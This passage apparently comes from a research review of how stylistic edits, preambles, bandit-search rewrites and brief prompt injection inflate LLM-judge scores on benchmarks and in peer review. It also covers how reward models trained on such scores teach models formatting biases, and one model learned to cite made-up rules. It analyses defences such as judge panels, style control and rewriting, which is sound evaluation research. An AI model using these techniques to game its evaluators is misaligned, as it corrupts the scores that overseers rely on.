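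| Judge | Without preambles | With preambles | Gain | Share of the gain with Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (used in training) | 7.29 | 7.93 | 0.64 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 | 0.49 | 77% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 | 0.42 | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 48% |

Claude Haiku's gain is large given that the ordinary answers already scored 9.02 out of 10. The preambles closed 43% of the remaining gap to the maximum, compared with 24% for Command R+. Transfer was weaker on Arena-Hard, where the score rose by 3.5 points out of 100 with Command R+ as the judge and by 1.2 with GPT-4.

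The preambles also raised the scores of answering models that the generator hadn't been trained with, but the gains varied. Command R7B gained 0.39 points from a generator trained with Command R, but only 0.11 from one trained with Llama 3.1 70B. Llama gained 0.15 and 0.13 points from the two generators trained with Command models, almost as much as the 0.16 it gained from the generator trained with Llama itself.

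### What each judge rewards

Yang and colleagues explain BITE's poor transfer by differences in taste. For each judge, they fitted a linear regression to the answers from all the attacks on it:

Δs = β₀ + Σ_j β_j Δf_j + error

Δs is the change in score from the original answer, and Δf_j is the change in feature j of the text, such as length, number of paragraphs or formality. The coefficient β_j estimates how much the score changes when that feature increases by one unit and the others stay the same. If the coefficient for length were 0.01 per token, an edit that added 50 tokens would raise the predicted score by half a point.

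All five judges had positive coefficients for length and italics, but they differed on special characters. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, with coefficients of about 0.25, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave such answers lower scores. An edit that adds these characters could therefore raise an answer's score with one judge and lower it with another.

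These profiles are rough, partly because BITE changes several features at once when it edits an answer. Converting an answer to JSON, for example, adds brackets and quotation marks but also breaks up the prose, so a coefficient for special characters may partly reflect how the judge scores JSON. Yang and colleagues say they used 18 features, but the list in their appendix defines only ten, not including special characters. The significance tests probably also overstate the certainty, because successive answers in a run share most of their text.

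The profiles also do not predict the transfer results well. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 have opposite preferences on special characters, yet edits found on Qwen3 transferred well and DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest target. Features that both judges reward, such as length, may have mattered more.

### Do judges inherit their tastes?

Developers often train new models on text that other models have written. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student model may pick up its teacher's stylistic preferences from this text. If Qwen3's output had helped to train other judges, edits that work on Qwen3 would also work on them. A student could also have preferences that its teacher lacks, so edits found on the student might not work on the teacher. This would explain why transfer is asymmetric. Yang and colleagues propose using transfer rates as a clue to which models were trained on another model's output.

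This remains a hypothesis, since they present no evidence about the judges' training data. The release dates also count against its simplest form. The Qwen3 version in the transfer test came out in July 2025. The DeepSeek-R1 version came out in May and the other three judges are older still, so none of the four can have learned from that Qwen3 version. Earlier Qwen models could have influenced them, or all five judges could have learned similar preferences from the same human ratings or web text.

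Differences in noise could produce the same asymmetry without any teaching. If Qwen3 gives nearly the same score each time it grades an answer, few edits would succeed against it by luck, so more of the successful ones would also work on other judges. Edits found on other judges would also rarely succeed on Qwen3 by chance. With a noisier judge, fewer of the edits found on it would work elsewhere, and more edits from other judges would succeed on it by chance.

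The peer-review experiment is weak evidence for this. The starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.97 with DeepSeek-R1, the highest of the five judges, and 0.19 with Qwen3. But the spread may reflect differences between the texts rather than noise. Having each judge grade the same unchanged answers several times would show which it is.

### Why the three methods transfer differently

Part of the conflict comes from how the studies measure transfer. Kaneko reports average gains, as do Alazraki and colleagues, while Yang and colleagues count successes. Suppose every edited answer gains 1.5 points with the first judge and 0.75 with the second, so that half of the gain carries over. The transfer rate is 0% if a success requires a gain of at least one point, but 100% if any gain counts. It is unclear which definition Yang and colleagues apply in the transfer test.

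The rest of the difference is easier to see if we divide the gain into three parts:

gain with the first judge = shared effect + effect peculiar to that judge + luck

When a search finds an edit that raises one judge's score, the measured gain can come from features that most judges reward, from that judge's own preferences, and from luck, because the search keeps the best of many noisy scores. A second judge not used in the search should on average show only the gain from the features that most judges reward, or less if it penalises what the first judge rewards.

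If the three parts are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 points, the gain is 2 points on the first judge and 0.8 on the second, so only 40% seems to transfer. But if the first judge graded the chosen answer again, the gain would be about 1.5 points, and 53% of that transfers. Yang and colleagues select only answers that succeeded on the first judge, which sets its success rate at 100%, and they don't report having that judge grade the answers again. We can infer that some of BITE's apparent failures to transfer are lucky scores that would also have disappeared with the original judge, but we can't tell how many from their data.

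Luck should affect BITE most, because Kaneko's search averages repeated scores and the preamble method does not select among answers. BITE also tailors its edits to how one judge scores one answer, while the preamble generator learns what raises scores across many questions. Both differences predict the observed order, in which BITE's edits transfer least and the preambles transfer most. The studies also used different judges and tasks, which could account for some of the gap.

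An edit that really improves an answer should also transfer between judges, so transfer alone is not evidence of a shared bias. The preambles are the clearest case of shared bias because all four judges raised their scores while human experts saw almost no difference.

### Keeping the judge secret

Because edits found on one judge work less well on another, a simple defence may be to keep the judge model secret. Averaged over Kaneko's three rows, the gain falls from 1.63 points to 0.80 when the attacker searches against a model other than the judge. Kaneko concludes that secrecy weakens the attack but does not prevent it.

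Keeping the judge's identity secret also prevents an attacker from deliberately using the same model to write the paraphrases. Using the same model for both gave noticeably larger increases with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and slightly larger ones with Gemini 2.5.

However, hiding the judge's name is not enough if the attacker can still see its scores. BITE uses only the score it gets after each edit, so it would work just as well on an anonymous judge. Kaneko notes that OLMo 3 and Qwen3 30B raised scores although neither served as a reviewer, and takes this as a sign that attackers can succeed without knowing the reviewing model. But both models received the target's scores throughout the search, so their success shows only that an attacker who sees the scores does not need the judge's name.

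The operator therefore also has to limit access to the scores. A conference can accept one version of each paper and reveal the outcome only at the end. This isn't possible for a leaderboard that returns a score for every submission, and keeping its judge secret would also make its results harder for others to reproduce. Even without feedback, an attacker could search against several likely judges and keep only the edits that work on all of them. Those edits would probably transfer better than the ones in these experiments, which were each found using a single judge.

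### Averaging a panel of judges

A panel of judges can cancel out preferences that its members do not share. Based on BITE's profiles, averaging Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores with o3-mini's would offset some of the reward for special characters, but it would do little about length or italics, which both judges reward.

Kaneko's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a panel or a secret judge would reduce an attacker's gain. If the attacker searches for edits using one member of a three-judge panel, that judge's score rises by 1.63 points on average and the other two rise by 0.80 each. The panel's average therefore rises by 1.08, about two-thirds of the gain on the known judge. Replacing the known judge with a secret one would leave about half of the 1.63-point gain.

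If the attacker can query the whole panel, the protection is weaker still. The attacker can use the average score as the reward and search for edits that raise the scores of most members. Each round takes more queries because several judges have to grade every version, but the average is less noisy than a single score, so it gives the search better feedback.

Choosing judges from different developers may not make them very different. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

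n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n_eff is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise n_eff above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single judge's was 71.8%.

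Newer models seem to share even more errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three judges were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across the six frontier judges in the study, errors correlated about as strongly between judges from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

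Mixing strong and weak judges helped more. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to the six frontier ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel was not always more accurate, though. Its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

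Both studies measured ordinary mistakes, not reactions to edited style. Judges could share many factual errors and still react differently to markdown, as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did in Soumik's test. Still, the results show that an operator should measure how independent the judges are instead of inferring it from who developed them.

In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested panels directly against manipulation, but with prompt injection. Their strongest attack succeeded in 42.9% to 73.8% of cases against single judges, 26.8% against a mixed panel of five and 19.3% against a mixed panel of seven. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) describes this as a fall from 73.8% to 19.3%, which compares the panel of seven with Gemma 3 4B, the weakest single judge. The panel's rate was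 23.6 percentage points lower than that of Claude 3 Opus, the most resistant single judge.

Voting alone would not explain such a low rate. The attack succeeded against the five named judges 59% of the time on average, and the panel needed 60% agreement, or five of seven votes, for a verdict. If the attack had succeeded against each member independently at that average rate, it would have won at least five votes about 39% of the time, twice the reported figure. The attacks may have been tuned to one member and transferred poorly to the rest, or the two judges the paper does not name may have been more resistant.

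Stylistic edits could be harder for a panel of judges to stop than hidden instructions. A hidden instruction tends to work completely or not at all, so a majority vote or a median can filter out the few judges that follow it. Longer answers or extra headings may raise most of the scores a little, which would also raise the median. None of these studies tested a panel against stylistic edits, and none of the three transfer experiments used a judge released after 2025.

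## Does this happen outside the laboratory?

In the experiments so far, researchers played the attacker and chose the judge. In practice, gaming a judge requires repeated access to its scores and a reason to want higher ones, and model developers have both.

### Leaderboards

Anyone can run AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard-Auto privately as often as they can pay for the judge, then publish only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, people cast the votes, but developers can still get repeated scores. LMArena's leaderboard policy lets a company test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels. The site collects at least 1,000 votes on a version, usually more, and sends the company the result privately. An earlier policy, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, also allowed the company to receive a sample of up to 20% of the votes.

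A search like BITE's would be slow under these rules. Twenty-five rounds would take at least 25,000 votes, and each result would describe a whole model, not a single answer. A company would do better to train a few versions with different styles and compare them.

The best-known case involves Llama 4 Maverick, a model that Meta released for download in April 2025. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, earned by an "experimental chat version" that was not the version people could download. Three days later, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons. In an accompanying statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that it was changing its policies. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on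 Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that the model was a chat-optimised version and that it was testing different versions. The article also notes that no rule specifically banned customised models.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) says the answers in the released comparisons were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked only 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

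Meta tuned a model's style for a ranking decided by human voters rather than an LLM judge, and the voters may really have liked its answers better. The downloadable version ranked low, but its rank does not isolate the effect of style, because it may have differed from the tuned version in other ways.

Private testing also lets companies benefit from luck. If a company tests nine equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each rating by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated one will look about 15 points better than it is, on average. Critics accused LMArena of giving some companies preferential access to private testing. LMArena answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025.

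Since September 2025, the site has marked scores as preliminary for models it tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes come in (Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*). New votes will correct a lucky score but not a gain from style, because the new voters will probably like the same things as the old ones.

Since at least April 2026, Arena has required companies to confirm in writing that the model they test before release is the one they intend to publish, and it removes models that turn out to differ. A company can no longer openly test one model and release another, as Meta did with Maverick, but it can still give the released model the style of Meta's test version.

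LMSYS (2024), which ran Arena at the time, introduced style control, a ranking that corrects for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. On hard prompts, the correction lifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B to third. The original correction did not cover emoticons, so it would have missed part of Maverick's style.

Style control was still in use in June 2026, according to Arena's FAQ, though not necessarily on every leaderboard. In August 2025, Arena switched its ranking of search models to uncorrected ratings while it studied how style affects votes there, because the effects differed from those in ordinary chat. In May 2026, it added corrections for two biases unrelated to style. In comparisons that start mid-conversation, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier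 turns had an advantage. Scale AI's competing leaderboard of human votes also uses style control, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

In October 2026, Arena also began using an LLM judge in its rankings. The judge decides whether an AI agent's command failed and why, and its verdicts count toward a score for how reliably the agent uses the command line. This gives developers some reason to optimize for a model's judgment as well as people's, although a failed command offers less room for style than an essay does. Judges that check answers for harmful content are also sensitive to presentation, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026).

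### Training

A developer can also unintentionally train a model to game a judge. A model trained on scores from a reward model or an LLM judge learns whatever raises those scores, and adding a list is usually easier than improving the content.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced this process from the judge's preferences to the finished model. For each of six formats, such as bold type, they collected answers that used the format and removed it to make 200 pairs that differed only in that format. An unbiased judge should prefer the formatted version about 50% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo and two open models that developers can use to score or compare answers in training. The last column comes from about 50,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena.

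| Format | GPT-4 Turbo | Skywork-Critic | ArmoRM | Did people favour it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 90% | 99% | 98% | Yes |
| Lists | 76% | 89% | 51% | Yes |
| Exclamation marks | 81% | 78% | 35% | Yes |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, ...") | 89% | 85% | 29% | Yes |
| Emojis | 87% | 97% | 55% | No |
| Links | 87% | 75% | 27% | No |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured every format, while ArmoRM strongly favoured only bold type and was biased against three of the others. The 76% figure for lists may be too high. In the detailed results, GPT-4 Turbo chose the list in 44.5% of pairs and called a tie in 53%, which gives 71% if each tie counts as half a win.

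The human column is weaker evidence than the others because the answers people voted on also differed in content. But if people are indifferent to emojis, Maverick's emojis probably did little for its rating, and the length and formatting of its answers are more likely to have helped.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger than people's. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote, the chosen answers were on average 20% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 36% on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge. But in UltraFeedback, another dataset that GPT-4 labelled, the difference was only 13%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 rated those answers separately on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The datasets contain different questions and answers, so this comparison is not enough to establish whether the separate ratings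 reduced the difference.

Formatting could also reverse a verdict. In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about the length of the shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both gave the correct length, about 148.5 metres, and GPT-4 chose the one with more rigorous notation. When Zhang and colleagues put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 chose that one instead.

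### How little data it takes

To see how a reward model learns such a preference, Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold type or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose lists in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer contained a list and the rejected one did not. When these made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it chose them 77.5% of the time.

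Bold type took a little more data. The share rose from 57.5% without any added pairs to 61% at 0.14%. That rise could be chance, with only 200 test pairs, but the share reached 88% at 0.7%.

So few examples are probably enough because the list is the only difference between the two answers in each added pair. Answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways, so a list is only a weak clue to which one people preferred.

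Ordinary training data produced at least as strong a bias as the planted examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the same kind of data with the formatted answers left in, it chose the answer with bold type in 89% of test pairs and the answer with a list in 92.5%.

### What the trained models did

Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model with planted biases towards bold type and lists to train a version of Llama 3 8B that initially rarely used bold. They compared two versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO) with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In DPO, the model writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and training makes the best more likely relative to the worst. In the one-round version, the model answers all 60,000 prompts before training starts, whereas in the three-round version it trains after each batch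 of 20,000. Like three-round DPO, PPO keeps scoring new answers as the model changes.

The last two rows of the table show models that other groups trained from the same starting point, with their own reward models and without the planted pairs.

| Model | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Correct on school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
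| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Another group's DPO model | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
| Another group's PPO model | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

Every model used more bold type and lists after training. The other groups' models changed about as much as the ones with the planted bias, and they are the better evidence of what happens when nobody is attacking.

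A rough calculation can explain why repeated rounds had a large effect on bold type. At the start, only 0.4% of answers contained it. If those answers were spread randomly across prompts, about 2% of prompts would have at least one among their five answers, so the reward model could seldom choose one. Once 4% of answers contain bold type, the share of prompts rises to about 19%, which gives the reward model more chances to choose it in the next round.

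The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 roughly doubled or tripled, while scores in mathematics and coding changed by only a few points. Some of the rise may reflect better answers, since most AlpacaEval prompts don't test mathematics or coding, and training on preferences can also teach a model to follow instructions better. But part of it probably comes from formatting, because the win rate corrects for length but not for bold type or lists, both of which the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favours. Human ratings would have helped to show how large that part is, but Zhang and colleagues did not collect any.

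One remedy is to remove the formatted examples from the training data, but this meant deleting 57% of the pairs, and the resulting reward model was worse at recognising better answers. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that scores quality and format separately. Its preference for bold type and lists almost disappeared, with little or no loss of accuracy. When they used a corrected reward model to rank eight well-known models, all four Llama-based models fell one to three places, while the GPT and Claude models rose.

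These experiments used small models and reward models from 2024. More recently, a model by Liu and colleagues learned from an LLM judge's scores to cite made-up usage rules, which goes well beyond style. Commercial developers reveal less about their training. Meta says it used Llama models as judges to label easy training examples for Llama 4 and then removed more than half of the data with that label. That judge assessed difficulty, so its stylistic biases would have mattered less than if it had supplied the reward.

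Public models show signs of a drift in style. Chen, Chiang and colleagues note in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that recent models on Chatbot Arena appear more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Training on preferences could explain this, but so could a deliberate choice to make chatbots friendlier.

### Peer review

Gaming a model reviewer might get a paper accepted, but only if the model's opinion counts towards the decision. Kaneko reports that two large AI conferences, AAAI and ICLR, piloted language-model tools to support reviewing in 2025. The ICLR announcement Kaneko cites is about using a model's feedback to improve reviews. An author has little to gain from restyling a paper if the tool comments on a human reviewer's draft. Kaneko links the AAAI pilot to the 2025 conference, but the press release dates from May 2025, after that conference, so it may concern the next one.

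Neither pilot, as Kaneko describes it, lets authors query the conference's own system. Authors normally submit one version of a paper and wait weeks or months for the reviews. Resubmitting it to another conference gets them a second opinion, but a search like BITE's needs 25 opinions.

An author could instead imitate the reviewing system by giving a commercial model the instructions that conferences publish for human reviewers, as Kaneko did, and having it score a paper as often as they like. This would be less useful than the real system, because only part of the gain carries over to a different reviewing model. The gain would probably shrink further if a conference used its own prompt or combined the model's opinion with those of human reviewers.

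The same approach might work on a human reviewer who privately asks a chatbot for an opinion, even if the author does not know which chatbot the reviewer uses.

Kaneko's experiments show that such an attack can raise a model's scores, but they don't show that authors use it. Real cases would be harder to recognise than the hidden instructions that some authors have put in their papers. An author might even carry out a small version of Kaneko's search without intending an attack, by asking a chatbot to review a draft, revising the abstract and asking again until the score stops rising.

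## Can style be taken out of the score or the text, or manipulation detected?

An author may game a reviewing model without meaning to, so a defence that looks for bad intentions can miss such cases. A more general defence is to keep style from affecting the grade. An operator can estimate the effect of style on the scores and subtract it, or rewrite every answer in the same plain style before the judge reads it.

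### Subtracting the effect of length

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval's win rates for length with logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. For each model on the leaderboard, the regression predicts how likely the judge is to prefer that model's answer. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training that uses the benchmark, lists three inputs: the instruction, the model, and the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's. In simplified notation:

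P(judge prefers the candidate) = σ( m + b·tanh(Δ/s) + c·d )

As in the training of reward models, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

- m is the candidate's quality compared with the baseline's.
- Δ is the length of the candidate's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so a few enormous answers cannot dominate.
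- b is the weight of length in the judge's verdicts on this candidate.
- d is the difficulty of the instruction, and c allows for candidates that cope better or worse with difficult instructions than the baseline does.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. This average is the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the candidate would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

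Suppose m is −0.2, b is 0.8 and the instruction is of average difficulty, so the last term is zero. If the candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, tanh(1) is 0.76 and the length term is 0.61. The predicted chance of winning is σ(0.41), or 60%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the candidate goes from winning to narrowly losing even though the judge has read the same answers.

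To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, for concise answers and then for verbose ones. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons against the model's ordinary answers, and the verbose answers won 64.3%, a gap of 41 points. The length-controlled win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%, so the correction cut the gap to about 10 points. Most of the remaining gap comes from the concise answers winning less than half the time. Some of that loss may be fair, since a short answer can leave out something useful.

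The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98, according to *RainbowPO*. This suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had rewarded length more than Arena's voters did. Those voters like long answers too, so the closer match does not mean that length has stopped mattering.

A developer could still get around the correction in principle. The regression estimates b from how verdicts vary with length across one model's answers. If every answer were 200 words longer than the baseline's, the length term would be constant and the regression could not separate it from m. Real answers vary more than that, but the correction still depends on the data the developer supplies.

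### Extending the correction to layout and tone

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the style control that Arena applies to human votes. It uses a similar regression, with one term for each feature of style:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + Σ_j γ_j x_j )

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. For each feature j, such as length or the number of headers, x_j is the difference between the two answers on a standardised scale, and γ_j is the weight that voters give to it. Arena ranks the models by β alone, which amounts to setting every x_j to zero.

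If models A and B are equally strong, γ for length is 0.25, and A's answers are typically one unit longer, A wins σ(0.25), or 56%, of the votes. An uncorrected ranking would put A about 43 points ahead on Arena's scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. The corrected ranking would give both models the same score.

Both methods adjust a model's ranking over many answers. They are less useful for a single paper under review, where there is nothing to average over and there may be a good reason for an unusual length.

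They also correct only for the features on their list. After the first version of style control, Chen and colleagues added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. An attacker can respond by using an unlisted feature, such as BITE's invented citations, which are neither long nor emotional.

A longer list of style controls can also overcorrect. According to the notes on Arena's *sentiment control*, the analysis is observational, and positive sentiment may go along with better answers. If stronger models are also friendlier, correcting for friendliness removes some of the credit they earned for better answers. Comparing answers that differ only in tone would avoid this, but votes on ordinary conversations can't provide such pairs.

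### Why did the correction fail against BITE?

Yang and colleagues adapted style control to test whether it would cancel BITE's gains. They collected answers from all their attacks, measured simple features such as length, headers and bold type, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the judge's score from those features alone. Then they subtracted the predicted contribution of style from each score.

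This correction had almost no effect. In pointwise grading on AlpacaEval, the average score of the attacked answers went from 8.546 to 8.571 and that of the original answers from 6.354 to 6.385, so BITE's 2.2-point advantage shrank by only 0.006 points. The correction worked best in pointwise grading on Arena-Hard-Auto, where it reduced the advantage from 2.41 to 2.19 points. A non-linear version with 18 features reduced it to 2.17. In pairwise comparison, the linear correction changed the advantage by at most 0.002 and the non-linear one by about 0.03.

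Yang and colleagues conclude that BITE exploits biases too subtle for these features to capture. But in their style profiles, longer answers were associated with larger score gains for all five judges. If length explains a good part of the gains, correcting for length should remove that part.

The fitting method could explain the conflict. For the profiles, Yang and colleagues compared each edited answer with the original answer to the same question. For the correction, they pooled the raw scores of answers to different questions. Long answers often belong to hard questions, on which models tend to score badly, and this can hide the benefit of padding. Here is an invented example with two questions:

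| Answer | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, original | 100 | 8 |
| Easy question, padded | 200 | 9 |
| Hard question, original | 500 | 5 |
| Hard question, padded | 600 | 6 |

On each question, 100 extra words add one point. But a straight line fitted to all four raw scores slopes down by about 0.65 points per 100 words, because the hard question has both the longer answers and the lower scores. A correction based on that line would raise each padded answer by 0.65 points relative to its original, increasing its advantage from 1 point to 1.65. A regression on the changes within each question would find the right effect and remove it.

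The published figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. The standard deviation of the original answers' scores on AlpacaEval fell only from 2.719 to 2.708, so the style features accounted for almost none of the variation among those answers. We would expect this if the difficulty of the questions affected scores much more than style did.

AlpacaEval's correction includes a term for the difficulty of the instruction, and Arena always compares two answers to the same prompt. The version that failed against BITE neither accounts for difficulty nor compares answers to the same prompt, so its failure is weak evidence against the corrections that leaderboards use. Yang and colleagues could run a fairer test without new queries by multiplying each answer's change in length by the coefficient from the judge's profile and subtracting the result.

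Even a well-fitted correction would leave some of the advantage, because the lucky scores that BITE's search selects do not depend on any feature of style, and a simple list of features misses the false citations. Length may also have a reliable but small effect in the profiles, in which case there was little to subtract. The profiles show which coefficients are statistically significant, but not how many points of BITE's total gain each feature explains.

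### Rewriting every answer in one style

Style normalisation removes stylistic differences between answers before the judge scores them. A second model, N, rewrites each answer *a* plainly, and the judge scores the rewrite, giving J(*q*, N(*a*)) instead of J(*q*, *a*). If N turned all answers with the same claims into the same text, restyling an answer could not raise its score, but a language model can only approximate this.

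Yang and colleagues used a helper model to remove stylistic elements from all answers, including unattacked ones. The table gives average scores before and after.

| Setting | Original answers | BITE's answers | BITE's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, pointwise | 6.35 → 6.29 | 8.55 → 6.67 | 2.20 → 0.38 |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | −0.83 → −0.95 | 0.27 → −0.92 | 1.10 → 0.03 |
| Arena-Hard, pointwise | 6.09 → 5.45 | 8.50 → 5.51 | 2.41 → 0.06 |
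| Arena-Hard, pairwise | −1.00 → −1.14 | 0.55 → −1.07 | 1.55 → 0.07 |

Rewriting removed 83% of BITE's advantage in the first row and at least 95% in the other rows, far more than any other defence in the paper.

Part of the drop is probably luck, because BITE's 8.55 is the highest of 26 noisy gradings and the 6.67 comes from a single new grading. The rewriting's share of the drop is unknown without a second grading of the unaltered answers.

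The averages may also hide large differences between the two scores for individual questions. After rewriting, pointwise scores on AlpacaEval had a standard deviation of 2.63 for the original answers and only 0.92 for BITE's. If these figures describe the spread across the same questions, the difference between a question's two scores must have a standard deviation of at least 2.63 − 0.92 = 1.71 points. The figures for Arena-Hard-Auto give nearly the same minimum, 1.70.

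So the rewriting did not return each answer to its old score. This could have happened because weak answers kept much of what they had gained from BITE while strong ones fell below their original scores. Such errors could be acceptable in a leaderboard that averages over hundreds of questions, but not when grading individual answers or using the scores to choose training data.

Rewriting lowered the original answers' scores by 0.64 points on Arena-Hard-Auto, more than a quarter of what BITE had gained there. Yang and colleagues point out that no true score exists to compare this with, so the drop alone doesn't show that rewriting damaged the answers. The scores should fall if the judge had been giving the original answers credit for their style as well. But many of the benchmark's prompts are technical, and rewriting may have broken code or dropped a step. The standard deviation of these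 scores rose from 2.55 to 2.84, so rewriting did not lower all of them by the same amount. Having people compare a sample of answers before and after rewriting would show which explanation is right.

### When is rewriting practical?

Rewriting the answers in a chat benchmark takes a modest amount of compute. Arena-Hard-Auto would need 500 extra model calls for each candidate, each producing about as much text as the original answer. A scientific paper is much harder to rewrite because the helper model would have to reproduce thousands of words, along with formulas and tables. A single dropped "not" or altered number could deprive an honest author of a good review.

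In some tasks, style is part of what the judge should grade. A user may ask for a cheerful birthday message, a reply in JSON or an explanation in two sentences. Converting the answers to plain prose would erase the difference between a model that followed the request and one that ignored it. An operator could exempt such tasks from conversion, but an attacker would then target them.

Yang and colleagues accept that rewriting can work in simple cases such as AlpacaEval, but consider it inappropriate for paper reviewing, benchmarking and data curation because of the cost, the risk of distortion and the loss of legitimate style. This distinction is unclear, since AlpacaEval is itself a benchmark. A better criterion might be whether the task has a right answer that stays the same when the response is rewritten in plain prose.

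The experiment also doesn't test an attacker who knows about the rewriting. BITE found its answers by querying an unprotected judge, and the helper model rewrote them only afterwards. An attacker with access to the protected system would receive J(*q*, N(*a′*)) as feedback in every round, and the search would work as before. Adding an emoji would not raise the score, so the bandit would soon stop selecting that edit and select ones that the helper model leaves in, such as an irrelevant fact or a false citation. More confident wording might also survive the rewriting.

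Such a search may find less to exploit, because the edits that survive are closer to changes of content than of style. But nobody has measured this, and replaying old attacks can make a defence look better than it is. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) studied a different kind of manipulation and defence in *Same Facts, Different Decision*. One defence blocked 55% of recorded attacks but cut successes by only 30% when they reran the attack against it.

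### Paraphrasing papers

Kaneko tried a lighter version of the same idea on papers, using a model to paraphrase the manipulated abstract once more before the reviewing model read it. The paraphrase was not meant to make the style plainer. It lowered the inflated scores, but not to their original level.

A real defender would not know which part of a paper the author had optimised, so Kaneko also tested paraphrasing one to ten random paragraphs outside the abstract. Scores fell gradually as the model paraphrased more paragraphs, but by less than when it paraphrased the abstract.

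It is surprising that this worked, since the manipulated text was unchanged. Kaneko argues that the attack depends on particular wording in a particular context, so changes elsewhere in the paper can disturb it. Two simpler explanations are also possible. A new review replaces the lucky score that the search had selected, and paraphrasing a paper in ten places may make it slightly worse. Applying the same treatment to unmanipulated papers would have tested both.

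Paraphrasing may also do less than normalisation, because if a search raises the score by making the abstract's claims sound stronger, a faithful paraphrase will keep them strong.

### Varying the judge's prompt

An operator can also leave the answers as they are and vary the judge's prompt between gradings. Yang and colleagues wrote three versions of the prompt with the same meaning and had the judge use one at random in each round of the search. BITE's average lift fell 43%, from 3.11 to 1.77 points.

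The defence needs no extra model calls and leaves the text unchanged. Edits that suit only one wording of the prompt no longer help, and the attacker gets noisier feedback. But the remaining lift of 1.77 points is still 22% of the scale, and Yang and colleagues count the attack as effective. The starting lift of 3.11 is higher than BITE's usual 2.2 to 2.4 points in pointwise grading, so the test probably covered only some of the judges or questions. The reduction might be different for the others.

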